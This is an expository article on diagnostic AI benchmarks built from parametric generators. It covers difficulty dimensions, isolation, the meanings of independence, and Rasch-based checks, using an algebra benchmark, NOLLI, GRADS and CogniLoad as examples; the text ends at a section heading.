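# Diagnostic benchmarks built from parametric generators: choosing, isolating and testing difficulty dimensions

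## What a diagnostic benchmark is, and the algebra benchmark used as the main example

A diagnostic benchmark is a set of test problems built to find out why an AI model fails, as well as how often. An ordinary benchmark gives only the share of problems the model got right. If a language model scores 60% on an algebra test, it may have missed the expressions with deeply nested brackets, the long ones, or the ones with eight-digit numbers, and the score alone doesn't show which. Examining the wrong answers often doesn't identify the cause either, because these properties occur together in most collections. A long expression, for example, usually has more nesting and more numbers than a short one.

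Developers of diagnostic benchmarks now often use a program to write the problems. The program has settings for properties such as depth, length and the size of numbers. The developer raises one setting at a time and watches where the model's accuracy drops.

A small program of this kind can illustrate the basic terms. It writes sums of one-digit products. The user supplies K, the number of products to add, and a random seed, a number that determines all the program's random choices, so the same K and seed always give the same output. With K = 3, the program might print 4×7 + 2×9 + 5×3, and it also computes the answer, 61. That sum, with its checkable answer, is an *item*. The program is a *parametric generator* because it writes new items from chosen settings and a seed. K is a *difficulty dimension*, a property of items that the generator sets and that is meant to make them harder in one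 particular way. K = 3 is one *level* of that dimension.

The generator also has a second setting, d, for the number of digits in each factor. A *configuration* is one combination of levels across all dimensions, such as K = 3 and d = 2, and 41×27 + 63×18 + 95×52 is an item in that configuration. A model's *profile* is its set of scores, one for each dimension, or the set of levels at which it starts to fail. A model that can handle up to 20 one-digit products, and four-digit factors when there are only two products, has the profile (20, 4). *Isolation* means changing one dimension while a stated list of other properties stays fixed. The list is necessary because changing one dimension nearly always changes something else; for example, thirty products take up more characters than three.

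### From item forms to generated benchmarks

Educational testing had such generators, at least on paper, well before AI research did. *The Comparability of the Statistical Characteristics of Test Items* (Meisner, Luecht and Reckase, 1993) traces the idea to Wells Hively, who in 1963 developed the "item form", a sentence with a fixed structure, one or more blanks, and a list of permitted entries for each blank. The paper's example is a linear equation with three blanks. If each blank can be any whole number from 2 to 20, the form defines 19³ = 6,859 items, all testing the ability to solve one type of equation.

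Part of the motive was diagnostic, because critics of existing tests complained that a score which only ranks people against each other gives little information about what they can do. Hively and co-workers tried out item forms in 1968 and got mixed results. Whole tests built from the same forms gave nearly equivalent scores, but the items within a single form varied more than the researchers had hoped, and they said they had "only moderate faith" in item forms as a basis for detailed diagnosis. In 1973, Durnin and Scandura objected that item forms group problems by how they look rather than by the skills a person needs to solve them.

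Psychometricians, who study how tests measure abilities, later named the two kinds of feature that a generator can vary. *Radicals* are features that should change an item's difficulty, and *incidentals* are surface features that should not. The names come from Sidney Irvine's work in *Item generation for test development* (2002), edited by Irvine and Kyllonen. *Automatic Item Generation Measurement Models Respecting the Stochastic Sampling Space* (Jahn, Jendryczko and Nussbeck, 2026) illustrates them with a memory test in which people memorise a list of numbers. The number of digits in each number is the radical, since three-digit numbers are harder to remember than two-digit ones. The particular numbers and their order are incidentals. Items with the same radicals and different incidentals are *isomorphs*, and a test developer wants to be able to exchange one for another. In the small generator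 above, K and d are the intended radicals, and the digits determined by the seed are the incidentals.

Both labels are hypotheses about difficulty, and they can turn out wrong. In the memory test, as Jahn and colleagues point out, the developer may have to exclude numbers like 222, which are too easy to remember. Meisner and colleagues found a less obvious case. They used 16 generators to write 128 mathematics items for eight forms of an American college-entrance test, with about 426 people taking each form. Ten generators produced items of about equal difficulty and six did not. One of the six asked for the sum of the two solutions of a quadratic equation such as x² + x − 12 = 0. In one cluster of versions about 46% of people answered correctly, in the other about 56%, and the harder versions were the ones in which the coefficient of x was 1. A number that was supposed to be an incidental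 had apparently behaved like a radical. (Statistical tests for such labels exist, and come up under the choice of dimensions.)

In AI research, three generated test sets from the mid-2010s already have most features of the current ones. Zaremba and Sutskever (2014), in *Learning to Execute*, generated short Python programs and trained a neural network to predict their output. Their generator had two settings, the number of digits in the integers and the number of times operations could combine with each other, and raising either made the task harder. Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, released the 20 bAbI tasks, which are short stories with questions, generated by simulating characters who walk about and pick things up. They modelled the tasks on software testing, so that each would check one skill and be "as independent from others as possible".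 Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) used the word "diagnostic" in the title of *CLEVR*, a set of about a million generated questions on pictures of simple solids. They objected that earlier visual tests "conflate multiple sources of error", and they attached to each question a small program listing the operations needed to answer it. CLEVR and the bAbI tasks did not stay hard for long. *DDRprog* (2018) notes that new architectures quickly solved CLEVR, and *Universal Transformers* (2018) reports error rates at or near zero on the first bAbI tasks.

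A generator with adjustable levels avoids that problem, because its owner can raise the difficulty as models improve. But an adjustable generator need not be diagnostic. *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2026) describes a suite that generates problems in logic, planning, grammar and equation solving, and uses outside solvers to check the answers. A single number controls the difficulty of each task. It is a *bundled setting*, meaning that raising it changes several things together, such as the depth of a proof, the number of variables or the length of a plan. This suits the suite's purpose, which is mainly to supply training data of graded difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5 models failed more often at the high setting on most of the tasks, which confirmed that the setting worked, but we can't tell from those results which of the bundled changes caused the additional failures.

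### The algebra benchmark of Patil and colleagues

By contrast, the algebra benchmark in *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, April 2026) gives every source of difficulty its own setting. The paper criticizes existing mathematics benchmarks for varying expression depth, operator type, number size and branching all together. It defines nine difficulty dimensions and connects each to a kind of failure reported in earlier studies of language models. Several of the definitions refer to an expression tree, a diagram in which every operator sits above the values it combines.

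| Dimension | What the generator changes | An easy item and a harder one | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1, syntactic length | Number of tokens (numbers and operators) in a chain of additions | 3+2+6 (5 tokens); a sum of 376 terms (751 tokens) | 9, from 5 to 751 tokens |
| D2, tree depth | Longest path from the top of the expression tree to a number | 3+2 (depth 1); 3+7×(6+5×(2+5×(3+3×4))) (given as depth 6) | 8, from depth 1 to 8 |
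| D3, operator score | The operator, ranked by expected hardness | −3 (score 2); 2^7 (score 22) | 12 operator levels |
| D4, working memory | Number of separate products to add up | 3×2+6×5 (2 products); 6×7+5×3+8×4+… (30 products) | 14, from 2 to 200 products |
| D5, compositional branching | Operations inside each of two branches | 3+2+6 (none); 2×(9+9×(2+2+8+…)) (30 per branch) | 9, from 0 to 30 operations |
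| D6, solution ambiguity | Number of different valid ways to solve the item | 3x+6=−9 (one); (8²−2²)/(8+2) (four or more) | 8 problem types |
| D7, counting load | Number of identical terms in a sum | 7+7+7+7+7 (5 terms); 5+5+5+… (300 terms) | 11, from 5 to 300 terms |
| D8, sequential chain length | Steps that each need the result of the step before | 3+4 (1 step); (((2+3+5−5+3)×3+3−3+6)×2…) (12 steps) | 12, from 1 to 12 steps |
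| D9, numeric magnitude | Digits in each factor of a multiplication | 3×2; 492950566229566×177454928531585 | 6: 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 15 digits |

Some of these dimensions are easy to confuse. D4 is the number of parallel branches in the tree, and D5 is the amount of work inside each one. D8 differs from D4 in what the model has to keep track of. A D8 chain has a single running result, which each step changes and passes on, and the expected problem is that an early mistake makes the later results wrong. In a D4 sum the products are trivial, and the expected problem is keeping track of them all until they are added. D7 removes even the multiplication, so the model only has to count how often the same number occurs.

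The design starts from a baseline with every dimension at its minimum. Patil and colleagues describe each generator as raising one dimension while keeping the other eight at their minimum values. Experimenters call this a *one-at-a-time design*, unlike a *factorial design*, which tests combinations of levels. For example, the length generator uses only addition and one-digit numbers as the chain grows from 3 terms to 376. The generator for D8 uses addition, subtraction and multiplication, and it keeps the running value between −50,000 and 500,000 so that a long chain does not also involve huge numbers.

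Programs write all the items and mark all the answers. The generators write each item in prefix notation, where the operator comes first, so "mul add 3 2 sub 6 5" stands for (3+2)×(6−5). This makes length and depth easy for a program to compute. SymPy, software that manipulates formulas exactly, then checks every item. Patil and colleagues discard and replace any item that takes SymPy more than 12 seconds, causes an error or lacks a clean finite answer. They convert the remaining items to ordinary notation and ask the models to solve them step by step and put the final answer on its own line. An answer counts as correct if it is within 0.5% of the true value or within 0.05 of it.

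They report 50 items per level, which makes 4,450 items across the 89 levels of the nine dimensions. The seven models were Llama 3 8B, Ministral 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o Mini. A figure such as 8B is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, in billions. All seven date from 2024 or 2025, so the failure points below come from models that newer ones have since overtaken.

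### Where the seven models failed

Patil and colleagues give most weight to their result on D4. Every model scored 100% on sums of up to 12 products and 0% on sums of 30 or more. They place the collapse between 20 and 30 products; the benchmark has no level between 12 and 20. Qwen3 235B has about thirty times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but both failed at the same point. Patil and colleagues infer that the limit lies in the architecture. All these models are transformers, networks in which each token draws on earlier ones through attention, and attention has no dedicated registers for storing many intermediate results at once.

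Tree depth separated the models more. All of them scored 100% up to depth 4. At depth 5 Llama 3 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku dropped to 67%, and at depth 6 only GPT-4o Mini, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 235B still got anything right. Qwen3 235B lasted longest, with 67% at depth 7 and 17% at depth 8. (These are the appendix's figures. The main text of the article ranks Claude 3.5 Haiku above DeepSeek V3 on this dimension, which does not fit them.)

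On D5, Llama 3 8B failed first, falling to 17% at three operations per branch while the other six models were still at 100%. At five operations, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were down to 67%, while Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V3 still made no errors. By eight operations, only Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V3 were above 20%, and from twelve onwards all seven models were at or near zero. Here too the main text differs slightly, with Claude 3.5 Haiku at 20% at twelve operations.

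Most models' accuracy fell sharply when the D8 chains reached five to seven steps. GPT-4o Mini had the steepest drop, from 100% at four steps to 0% at five, and did not recover on longer chains. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 3 12B had scattered successes before reaching 0% at eight steps. Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V3 still solved some nine-step chains, but no model solved any twelve-step chains. Earlier work had stopped at nine steps and rated this kind of difficulty as only moderately destructive. Patil and colleagues revise that rating based on the results from the last three levels.

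Counting load, D7, produced the widest spread. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 100% at every level up to 300 identical terms, and Patil and colleagues think it most likely recognised the repeated addition and multiplied. Llama 3 8B failed from 25 terms onward. DeepSeek V3 stayed above 50% up to 60 terms and then declined. GPT-4o Mini's accuracy fell, jumped back to 100% at 100 terms, and then returned to zero, perhaps because it sometimes found the same shortcut. To separate counting from arithmetic, the benchmark pairs the D7 items with control items that reach the same result through exponentiation, without counting. If a model solves the control but misses the sum, Patil and colleagues attribute the failure to counting.

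The other four dimensions gave less regular curves.

- On D9, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku stayed at 100% up to eight-digit factors, several smaller models failed at four or six digits, and nobody managed fifteen.
- On D1, scores began to spread from about 75 tokens. Most models were near zero above 201 tokens, though Qwen3 235B still had 20% at the far end.
- On D3, there was no failure range. Accuracy was close to 100% for nearly every operator and never below 75%.
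- On D6, accuracy went up and down with no relation to the number of solution routes. Most models scored near zero on factoring quadratics, which has one standard method, and every model scored 100% on algebraic identities, which have many.

Patil and colleagues make three claims. The first is that each dimension is isolated, because its generator changes a single parameter while the other eight stay fixed. The second is that five of the nine dimensions (D2, D4, D5, D7 and D8) are independent of each other and together cover every algebraic failure mode documented for language models. They drop D1 because it stands in for depth and chain length, D6 because they believe its pattern reflects familiarity with operators, and D9 because large numbers only cause trouble under multiplication. They consider D3 the most important exclusion. They expect models to break down on calculus-level operators,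 which are beyond the range they tested, and would add an extended version of D3 to any full diagnosis. The third claim is that 250 problems, 50 for each of the five dimensions, are enough for "a complete diagnostic profile" of a model.

### Four meanings of "independent"

The middle claim depends on what "independent" means. The word has at least four senses in this literature, which require different evidence, and Patil and colleagues make statements that fit each one.

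| Sense | What has to be true | A statement of this kind in Patil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Separate settings | The generator can put one dimension at any level whatever the level of the other | One parameter varies while the other eight stay at their minimum |
| Additive effects | Raising one dimension costs the same at every level of the other, on a stated scale | D9 fails this test, since its effect depends on the operator |
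| Unrelated scores | Across models, doing well on one dimension does not go with doing well, or badly, on the other | A model's results on D2, D4, D5 and D8 predict almost nothing about D7 |
| Different processes | Different mechanisms inside the model produce the failures | Counting fails because of how models split text into tokens, D4 because of limits on attention |

Test developers who write generators usually think of independence in the sense of separate settings. Gierl, Zhou and Alves (2008), in *Developing a Taxonomy of Item Model Types to Promote Assessment Engineering*, call elements of an item independent if changing one has no effect on the others. In their example, a school problem about the cost of planting a lawn, the price per square metre can change freely. But if the lawn changes from a square to a circle, the question has to change from the side length to the radius, so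 shape and question are dependent. This definition does not concern the people who take the test. Jahn and colleagues, in their work on memory tests, assume that a person's abilities at different levels of a radical are correlated, even though the developer can set the level freely, because all the levels are supposed to measure the same thing.

The small generator can show how loosely the first three rows of the table are related. Suppose it can write all nine combinations of K = 2, 5 or 10 products and d = 1, 2 or 4 digits, so that the settings are separate. The two dimensions can still have a large *interaction*, which is the statistical term for the effect of one dimension depending on the level of another. For example, a model might score 95% at K = 2 and d = 1, 90% when only K rises to 10, 90% when only d rises to 4, and 30% when both rise. If the two five-point losses simply added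 up, the last score would be 85%. Models that are good at long sums may well be good at long numbers too, in which case the scores are also related.

If the developer limits the length of an item so that K = 10 never occurs with d = 4, the settings are no longer separate. In the eight remaining combinations, each step up in K might lower every model's score by 5 points and each step up in d might lower it by 10, whatever the level of the other. The effects would then add, even if some models started from a higher score and so did better on both dimensions.

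In another case, the length limit stays in place and there are four models. One handles both K = 10 and d = 4, one handles neither, one handles only K = 10, and one handles only d = 4. Their scores on the two dimensions have zero correlation. But the limit still ties the settings to each other, and all four models' scores might drop far more at K = 5 and d = 2 than the separate drops would predict, in which case the effects do not add. Each of the three properties can therefore hold while the other two fail.

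## Choosing difficulty dimensions and checking that they predict difficulty

Asking whether two difficulty dimensions are independent makes sense only if each one affects difficulty. Developers get candidate dimensions from at least four places, and psychometricians have a standard way of checking them.

### Where the candidates come from

Patil and colleagues started from failures that other researchers had reported. Tree depth, for example, comes partly from a 2019 study by Saxton and co-workers, who found that each extra level of nesting lowered accuracy by about 15%. Every dimension chosen this way has already caused trouble for some model, but the method misses failures that nobody has looked for, and a failure in one kind of model may not carry over to another. D6, solution ambiguity, rests on Lample and Charton's 2020 finding that their network for symbolic mathematics needed beam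 search, which keeps several candidate answers open as the network writes, whenever a problem had several solutions of equivalent length. That finding is about getting answers out of one specialised network, so it is only weak evidence that equations with more ways to solve them are harder for a chat model.

A developer can also start from a theory of cognition. CogniLoad, a benchmark of logic puzzles, uses cognitive load theory, which holds that material is hard for people when they have to keep a lot in mind at once. The theory distinguishes load from the material itself from load caused by irrelevant or badly presented information. A theory like this yields a short list of dimensions with a reason for each, and it can suggest a dimension before any model has failed on it. But because cognitive load theory was made for people, it gives no particular reason to expect trouble with counting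 sixty identical sevens. A person can tick them off one by one, yet most of the models in the algebra benchmark failed at this task.

Difficulty dimensions can also come from the formal structure of the task. PetriBench takes its dimensions from Petri nets, diagrams of systems in which counters move between places according to fixed rules. Its two main dimensions are scope (how much of the system a question concerns) and time horizon (how far into the future it extends). A program can compute such quantities exactly, so nobody has to judge which of two items has the longer horizon. The weakness is that a solver doesn't have to do all the work that the structure implies. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku probably did a single multiplication on a counting item whose structure implied 299 additions.

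Psychometricians who write items for people often begin by working out the steps of a solution. Shi, Wind and Lakin (2023), in *Exploring the Influence of Item Characteristics in a Spatial Reasoning Task*, used an object assembly test, in which a person sees loose pieces and chooses the figure they would form. Earlier research had divided the solution into three stages: taking in the pieces, ruling out answers that can't be right, and confirming the remaining answer piece by piece. Each stage suggests features that should affect its difficulty: the number of pieces and edges for the first, the number of obviously wrong answers for the second, and the number of moved or rotated pieces for the third. When the steps haven't already been described, researchers record eye movements or ask people to explain how they solved the items.

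This method can fail when a solver reaches the answer in an unintended way. Sun, Liu and Luo (2019) found a case in *Automatic Generation of Number Series Reasoning Items of High Difficulty*. Their generator produced the series 2, 5, 7, 12, 19 as a two-step item. The solver was supposed to take the differences (3, 2, 5, 7) and then notice that each one, from the third on, is the sum of the two before it. But the original series follows the same rule, so one step is enough. Sun and colleagues removed the item. AI models add a further risk, because the steps people describe may not be the steps a model takes.

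### From a setting to a measured difficulty

All four methods produce generator settings, but an item's difficulty has to be estimated from the answers that people or models give to it. The share of wrong answers is an awkward measure because it also depends on who took the test. For example, an item that 90% of strong students get right might be harder than one that 70% of weak students get right.

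The Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, separates the item from the test-taker. It gives every test-taker a *latent ability*, θ, an unobserved quantity that is supposed to explain their scores, and every item i a difficulty, b_i, on the same scale. The probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

P(correct) = exp(θ − b_i) / (1 + exp(θ − b_i))

The probability of a correct answer is 50% if ability equals difficulty, 73% if ability is one unit higher, and 88% if it is two units higher. A computer program estimates all the abilities (θ) and difficulties (b) together from the table of right and wrong answers, without using the items' features at this stage.

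The linear logistic test model, which Gerhard Fischer described in 1973, adds the features. It assumes that an item's difficulty is a weighted sum:

b_i = Σ_j q_ij η_j

Here q_ij is the amount of feature j in item i, which the developer knows from the generator, and η_j (eta) is the difficulty that one unit of the feature adds, which the program estimates from the answers. In practice, the formula also includes a constant that fixes the zero point of the scale.

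Suppose the small generator of sums of products has three features, weighted 0.2 for each product beyond the second, 1.5 for each digit beyond the first in every factor, and 0.6 if the item contains a subtraction. The last column below is for a test-taker with an ability of 2.

| Item | Weighted sum | Difficulty b | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 one-digit products, added | 0 | 0 | 88% |
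| 12 one-digit products, added | 10 × 0.2 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 2 two-digit products, one subtracted from the other | 1.5 + 0.6 | 2.1 | 48% |
| 7 two-digit products, with a subtraction | 5 × 0.2 + 1.5 + 0.6 | 3.1 | 25% |

The long sum in the second row and the short sum in the third are almost equally hard, but for different reasons, which are visible only in the separate weights.

The developer can also use the weights to test whether each feature is a radical or an incidental. If a feature's estimated η is clearly above zero, raising the feature makes items harder, as a radical should; if η is close to zero, the feature is behaving like an incidental. To judge the whole list of features, the developer compares the difficulties predicted by the weighted sums with those the Rasch model estimated for each item.

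Developers of AI benchmarks rarely do this, possibly because they have too few test-takers. Shi and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that about 30 people can be enough for stable Rasch estimates, while Patil and colleagues tested seven models. With so few, a developer can compare average accuracy between levels but can't learn much about single items.

### How well features predict difficulty for people

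Difficulty predictions can be very good when the test-takers are people. Sommer and Arendasy (2025), in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, review studies in which predicted and observed difficulty correlated at 0.89 to 0.96. These studies used sets of 120 to 320 items, each with its own combination of radicals. They all used a method that Arendasy and co-workers developed, in which the generator also suppresses features known to make items depend on irrelevant skills. For an older method that also derives radicals from a theory of the solution process, Sommer and Arendasy report correlations of 0.70 to 0.90.

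Expert judgement predicts difficulty less well. In the studies that Sommer and Arendasy collected, correlations between experts' guesses and observed difficulty ranged from 0.10 or less to 0.80. The guesses improved when the experts learned what earlier studies had found, and were especially poor for items too hard for the experts themselves.

Four individual studies show how such figures arise. Two are the studies of the object-assembly test and the number series. The third, *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models*, by Loe, Sun and colleagues (2018), also tested number series. In the fourth, *Mental Rotation Performance*, Rajeb, Krist and colleagues (2024) asked children which of four drawings of stacked cubes showed a different shape from the rest.

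| Study | Test-takers | Items analysed | Features | Correlation of predicted and estimated difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, number series | 466 students | 85 | 10 | 0.88 |
| Loe and colleagues, number series | 570 adults online | 49 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Shi and colleagues, object assembly | 73 schoolchildren, 101 undergraduates | 15 | 9 | 0.94 |
| Rajeb and colleagues, mental rotation | 129 children | 14 | 6 | 0.90 |

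Sun and colleagues applied the model to real data. Their zero point was an easy type of series, whole numbers that go up by a constant amount, such as 3, 6, 9, 12, 15. Multiplying by a constant instead of adding one contributed 0.98 to the difficulty, and using fractions contributed 3.15. Together these predict a difficulty of 4.13 for a series of fractions with a constant multiplier. Such series were much easier than that, so they added a third term of −1.78 for the combination, which lowered the difficulty to 2.35. Multiplication is harder than addition with whole numbers but easier with fractions, because adding fractions requires a common denominator and multiplying them doesn't.

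The two highest correlations in the table come from the two studies with the fewest items per feature, which should lower our confidence in them. In ordinary regression, nine features made of random numbers would on average explain 9/14, or 64%, of the variation among fifteen items, a correlation of about 0.8. Shi and colleagues' correlation of 0.94 is higher, but a fair test would apply the same weights to new items, which they planned to do next.

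In their study, a likelihood-ratio test rejected the linear logistic test model, which builds each item's difficulty from nine features, despite the correlation of 0.94. The test compares how probable the observed answers are under this model and under the Rasch model, which estimates a separate difficulty for each item. The test statistic was 54.17, whereas it would exceed 11.07 only one time in twenty if the features fully explained difficulty. Rajeb and colleagues also found a high correlation, 0.90, and a clear rejection.

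Both results can hold because the correlation measures how much of the spread in difficulty the features explain, while the test checks whether they explain all of it. The model has no error term, so two items with the same features must have exactly the same difficulty. If item difficulties have a standard deviation of one unit, a correlation of 0.94 leaves a typical prediction error of about a third of a unit per item. Shi and colleagues report standard errors of 0.29 for the easiest item's difficulty and 0.23 for the hardest's. Over fifteen items, prediction errors of a third of a unit are more than sampling error can explain. Testing more people would shrink the standard errors and strengthen the rejection, but the correlation would stay about the same.

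Loe and colleagues dealt with this by adding an error term for each item, so that the features only have to predict difficulty approximately. The new model fitted far better than the strict one, and the correlation stayed at 0.83. Under the strict model, all five of their proposed mental operations had a significant effect on difficulty. With the error term, one of them, recognising that the numbers form a single continuing series, no longer had a significant effect. The strict model leaves out whatever makes individual items unusual, so it overstates the certainty of the weights. A developer who wants to know whether a setting is a radical should use the model with the error term.

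A good prediction doesn't show that the theory behind the features is right, either. Loe and colleagues also analysed their data with an older list of components, and its predicted difficulties correlated at 0.98 with those from their own list. Some agreement was inevitable because the two lists are mathematically related. Finer statistical comparisons favoured the new list, but the correlations alone gave little basis for choosing between them.

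The mental-rotation study shows two further problems. Rajeb and colleagues coded the features after the children had taken the test, and the number of cubes received by far the largest weight, 3.65. But items with many cubes also tended to have differently coloured cubes, so it's unclear how much of that weight is due to each feature. A generator could have varied them separately. The weights also differed between groups. In a sample of 75 boys and 48 girls, colour made items harder for boys and easier for girls. A weight estimated from one group may not hold for another, which matters when a developer checks a dimension on a single AI model.

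### The operator ranking and solution ambiguity

Patil and colleagues did this with D3, the operator ranking. They had ranked the operators by how often each appears in training data, how many interactions between digits it requires, and how complicated a polynomial a computer needs to approximate it. Before the main experiment, they tested the ranking on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, keeping everything except the operator at its minimum. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical, was 0.863 with 20 problems per operator and 0.868 with 100.

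This is good evidence that the order is roughly right for that one model. The larger run reduced the influence of chance but couldn't show whether other models would produce the same order. The seven models in the main experiment don't settle this either, because they scored close to 100% on nearly every operator, which left almost no differences to rank. A rank correlation also ignores spacing, so the check doesn't support scores of 2 for negation and 22 for powers over any other numbers in the same order. Finally, the students found multiplication harder than addition for whole numbers but easier for fractions, which suggests that a ranking made with one-digit numbers may hold only for one-digit numbers.

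The logarithm is the clearest misfit. Patil and colleagues had ranked it ninth of twelve from easiest to hardest, but the small model got every logarithm problem right in both runs. They suggest that the model had memorised standard results such as ln(1) = 0 and ln(e) = 1. If so, the problems tested recall, and the natural remedy would have been to write problems without well-known answers. Instead, they kept the logarithm at its hard rank, arguing that human students get 40–60% of logarithm problems wrong and that this difficulty reaches language models through the text people write. That may be true, but it is a new hypothesis, and the only measurement they had was evidence against it.

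D6 fared worse. Its eight levels are eight kinds of problem:

1. a linear equation
2. two simultaneous equations
3. factoring a quadratic
4. three simultaneous equations
5. a cubic
6. a system with quadratics
7. cancelling and expanding
8. an algebraic identity

The number of ways to solve the problem is supposed to rise along this list, but so much else changes from one kind to the next that its weight can't be estimated from the scores. The scores also didn't follow the order. Patil and colleagues explain them by familiarity with operators, which they think D3 already covers. This is hard to accept, because every model succeeds on D3, so D3 can't explain why most of them fail at factoring quadratics. Familiarity of some kind may still be the cause, but D3 as tested didn't measure it.

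### Puzzles that get harder as they get shorter

Some developers define difficulty by a model's scores instead of guessing at it. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) did this in *NOLLI*, a set of 7,500 generated puzzles in English and Korean, covering 15 types such as Sudoku, ciphers and family relationships. They adjusted the generator for each type until a reference model, Gemini 3 Flash, got 75% of the Easy items right, 50% of the Medium ones and 25% of the Hard ones, give or take ten points. Then they tested 15 other models. Among the 12 that scored above 3% overall, accuracy fell from Easy to Hard in 255 of 300 combinations of model and task. So the order of difficulty mostly carried over from the reference model to others, a kind of check that the operator ranking lacks.

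Choi and colleagues found that in 7 of the 15 types, the most obvious measure of size didn't grow steadily from Easy to Hard. The Sudoku grid, for example, stayed at nine by nine, but the Hard puzzles had fewer numbers filled in. The Hard English cipher puzzles put a second cipher on top of the first, and the reference model's accuracy fell by 52 points even though the text to decode shrank from 20–24 letters to 6–10.

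In the most striking case, kinship, the model reads a conversation about a family photograph and must find the Korean term for one person's relationship to another. The reference model's accuracy dropped from 77% on Easy items to 31% on Hard items, even though the answer is four or five steps away along the chain of relations in Easy items and only two or three in Hard items.

It would be a mistake to conclude that shorter chains are harder. The number of irrelevant lines in the conversation rose from 15 to 112 at the same time, and the Hard items more often involved close relatives whose Korean terms differ in subtle ways. The linear logistic test model makes clear how little the tiers can say about the chain itself. On its scale, the fall from 77% to 31% is an increase in difficulty of about 2 units. If we leave the subtle terms aside, two things changed: the chain became about 2 steps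 shorter and the conversation 97 lines longer. Each of these pairs of weights fits the data:

| Difficulty added by one step | Difficulty added by one irrelevant line | Total change from Easy to Hard |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +0.031 | −1.0 + 3.0 = 2.0 |
| 0 | +0.021 | 0 + 2.0 = 2.0 |
| −1.0 | 0 | +2.0 + 0 = 2.0 |

In the first row, extra steps make items harder, as expected, but the irrelevant lines outweigh the effect. In the last row, extra steps make items easier. The Medium items don't help distinguish these explanations because they are about halfway on both dimensions, with three or four steps and 62 irrelevant lines. The kinship puzzles do show that chain length was not the main source of difficulty, unless longer chains really are easier. Measuring its effect would require items with the same number of irrelevant lines and different numbers of steps.

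### Single difficulty settings

*GRADS*, by Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), describes a system that writes research questions from large collections of documents, mainly to train AI agents. The user asks for Easy, Medium or Hard questions. For each question, the system builds a graph of the facts that lead to the answer, with a link wherever one fact can't be derived without another. The graph's depth, which is the length of its longest chain of links, is at most 3 for Easy questions and at least 8 for Hard ones. Language models judge which links are necessary, and no human has audited those judgements.

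A generator asked for harder questions may not produce them. Yang and colleagues asked an earlier system, WebShaper, for 20 questions at each difficulty level, based on software-development records. An agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 0.62 on the Easy questions, 0.75 on the Medium and 0.65 on the Hard, and by their measure the questions didn't get deeper from Easy to Hard. On questions from their own system, the agent's score fell from 0.78 on Easy to 0.72 on Medium and 0.52 on Hard.

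The use of depth as the measure of difficulty was justified by comparing several properties of the graphs with an agent's scores on 335 questions. Depth had the strongest rank correlation with the score (−0.45), followed by a measure of how much information passes through central facts (−0.39), the number of facts (−0.38) and the number of separate branches leading to the answer (−0.17). But depth explained only about 20–30% of the variation in scores, and it also correlated with the number of facts and the information measure, at roughly 0.6 to 0.85.

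A question with a chain of eight links needs at least nine facts, so deep questions are necessarily large, and some of the apparent effect of depth may come from size. From the published correlations, we can roughly estimate that controlling for the number of facts shrinks the correlation between depth and score from −0.45 to between −0.26 and −0.30, and that controlling for depth shrinks the correlation between the number of facts and score from −0.38 to between −0.15 and about zero. This suggests that depth matters in its own right, though less than the −0.45 correlation implies.

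For training, the overlap does little harm. A trainer mainly needs problems that are neither too easy nor too hard, so the bundled setting in *Reasoning Core* is also acceptable for this purpose. Yang and colleagues cite work which found that models learn most efficiently from problems they solve about half the time. After training on worked solutions to GRADS questions, a model with four billion parameters improved from 0.14 to 0.45 on their security benchmark and from 0.11 to 0.28 on the one built from software records.

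It matters more for diagnosis. The agent's drop from 0.78 to 0.52 could mean that it lost track of a long chain of reasoning or that it overlooked one fact among many, and a developer would try to fix these differently.

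## What it means to vary one dimension and hold the rest fixed

To find out which of two properties causes failures, a developer needs items that differ in one and match in the other. Everything else can't stay fixed when one setting changes, because an item's properties are linked by *identities*, equations that are true by definition. It is therefore incomplete to describe such a design, as developers often do, as changing one setting and holding everything else fixed.

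In the small generator of sums of products, the number of products, the length of the factors and the length of the item can't all vary independently. A sum of K products with d-digit factors contains 2K factors and therefore 2Kd digits, which is 20 digits when K = 5 and d = 2. A developer who raises K to 10 can either keep the two-digit factors and let the item grow to 40 digits, or keep the item at 20 digits and shrink the factors to one digit each. If the item grows, a drop in accuracy may come from its length. If the factors shrink, the easier multiplications may mask the added difficulty of having more products. The developer has to choose between these designs and state the choice, which is why the definition of isolation includes a list of fixed properties.

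### How CogniLoad generates a puzzle

CogniLoad, the benchmark based on cognitive load theory, shows how much this choice can matter. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2025), in *CogniLoad*, generate puzzles about people whose clothes, location or last meal keep changing. The generator has three settings: the total number of statements (N), the share of statements that are relevant, and an "intrinsic difficulty" (d). It works as follows:

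1. It picks the people, the attributes and the possible values of each attribute. With d = 3 there are three people with three attributes each, such as socks, gloves and music, and four possible values per attribute.
2. It chooses the person whom the final question will be about, and gives everyone starting values so that no two people are identical.
3. For each of the N statements, it decides at random whether the statement will be relevant or a distractor, in such a way that the requested share comes out at the end.
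4. It picks a target: the queried person for a relevant statement, somebody else for a distractor. It then writes a condition that fits the target's current state and a change that follows from it, as in "The people wearing green socks listen to electronic music." The condition and the change each involve between one and d attributes.
5. It discards the statement and tries again if, for example, a distractor would also affect the queried person.
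6. After the last statement, it asks for one randomly chosen attribute of the queried person.

The distractors have the same form as the relevant statements. A solver can ignore what happens to the other people, but has to check every condition against the queried person's current attributes to see whether each statement applies.

Kaiser and colleagues tested 22 models on all 140 combinations of five levels of d, four lengths from 20 to 250 statements, and seven shares from 5% to 95%. This factorial design varies the three settings separately, but the properties of the puzzles are still linked.

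### Two ways to change the share of relevant statements

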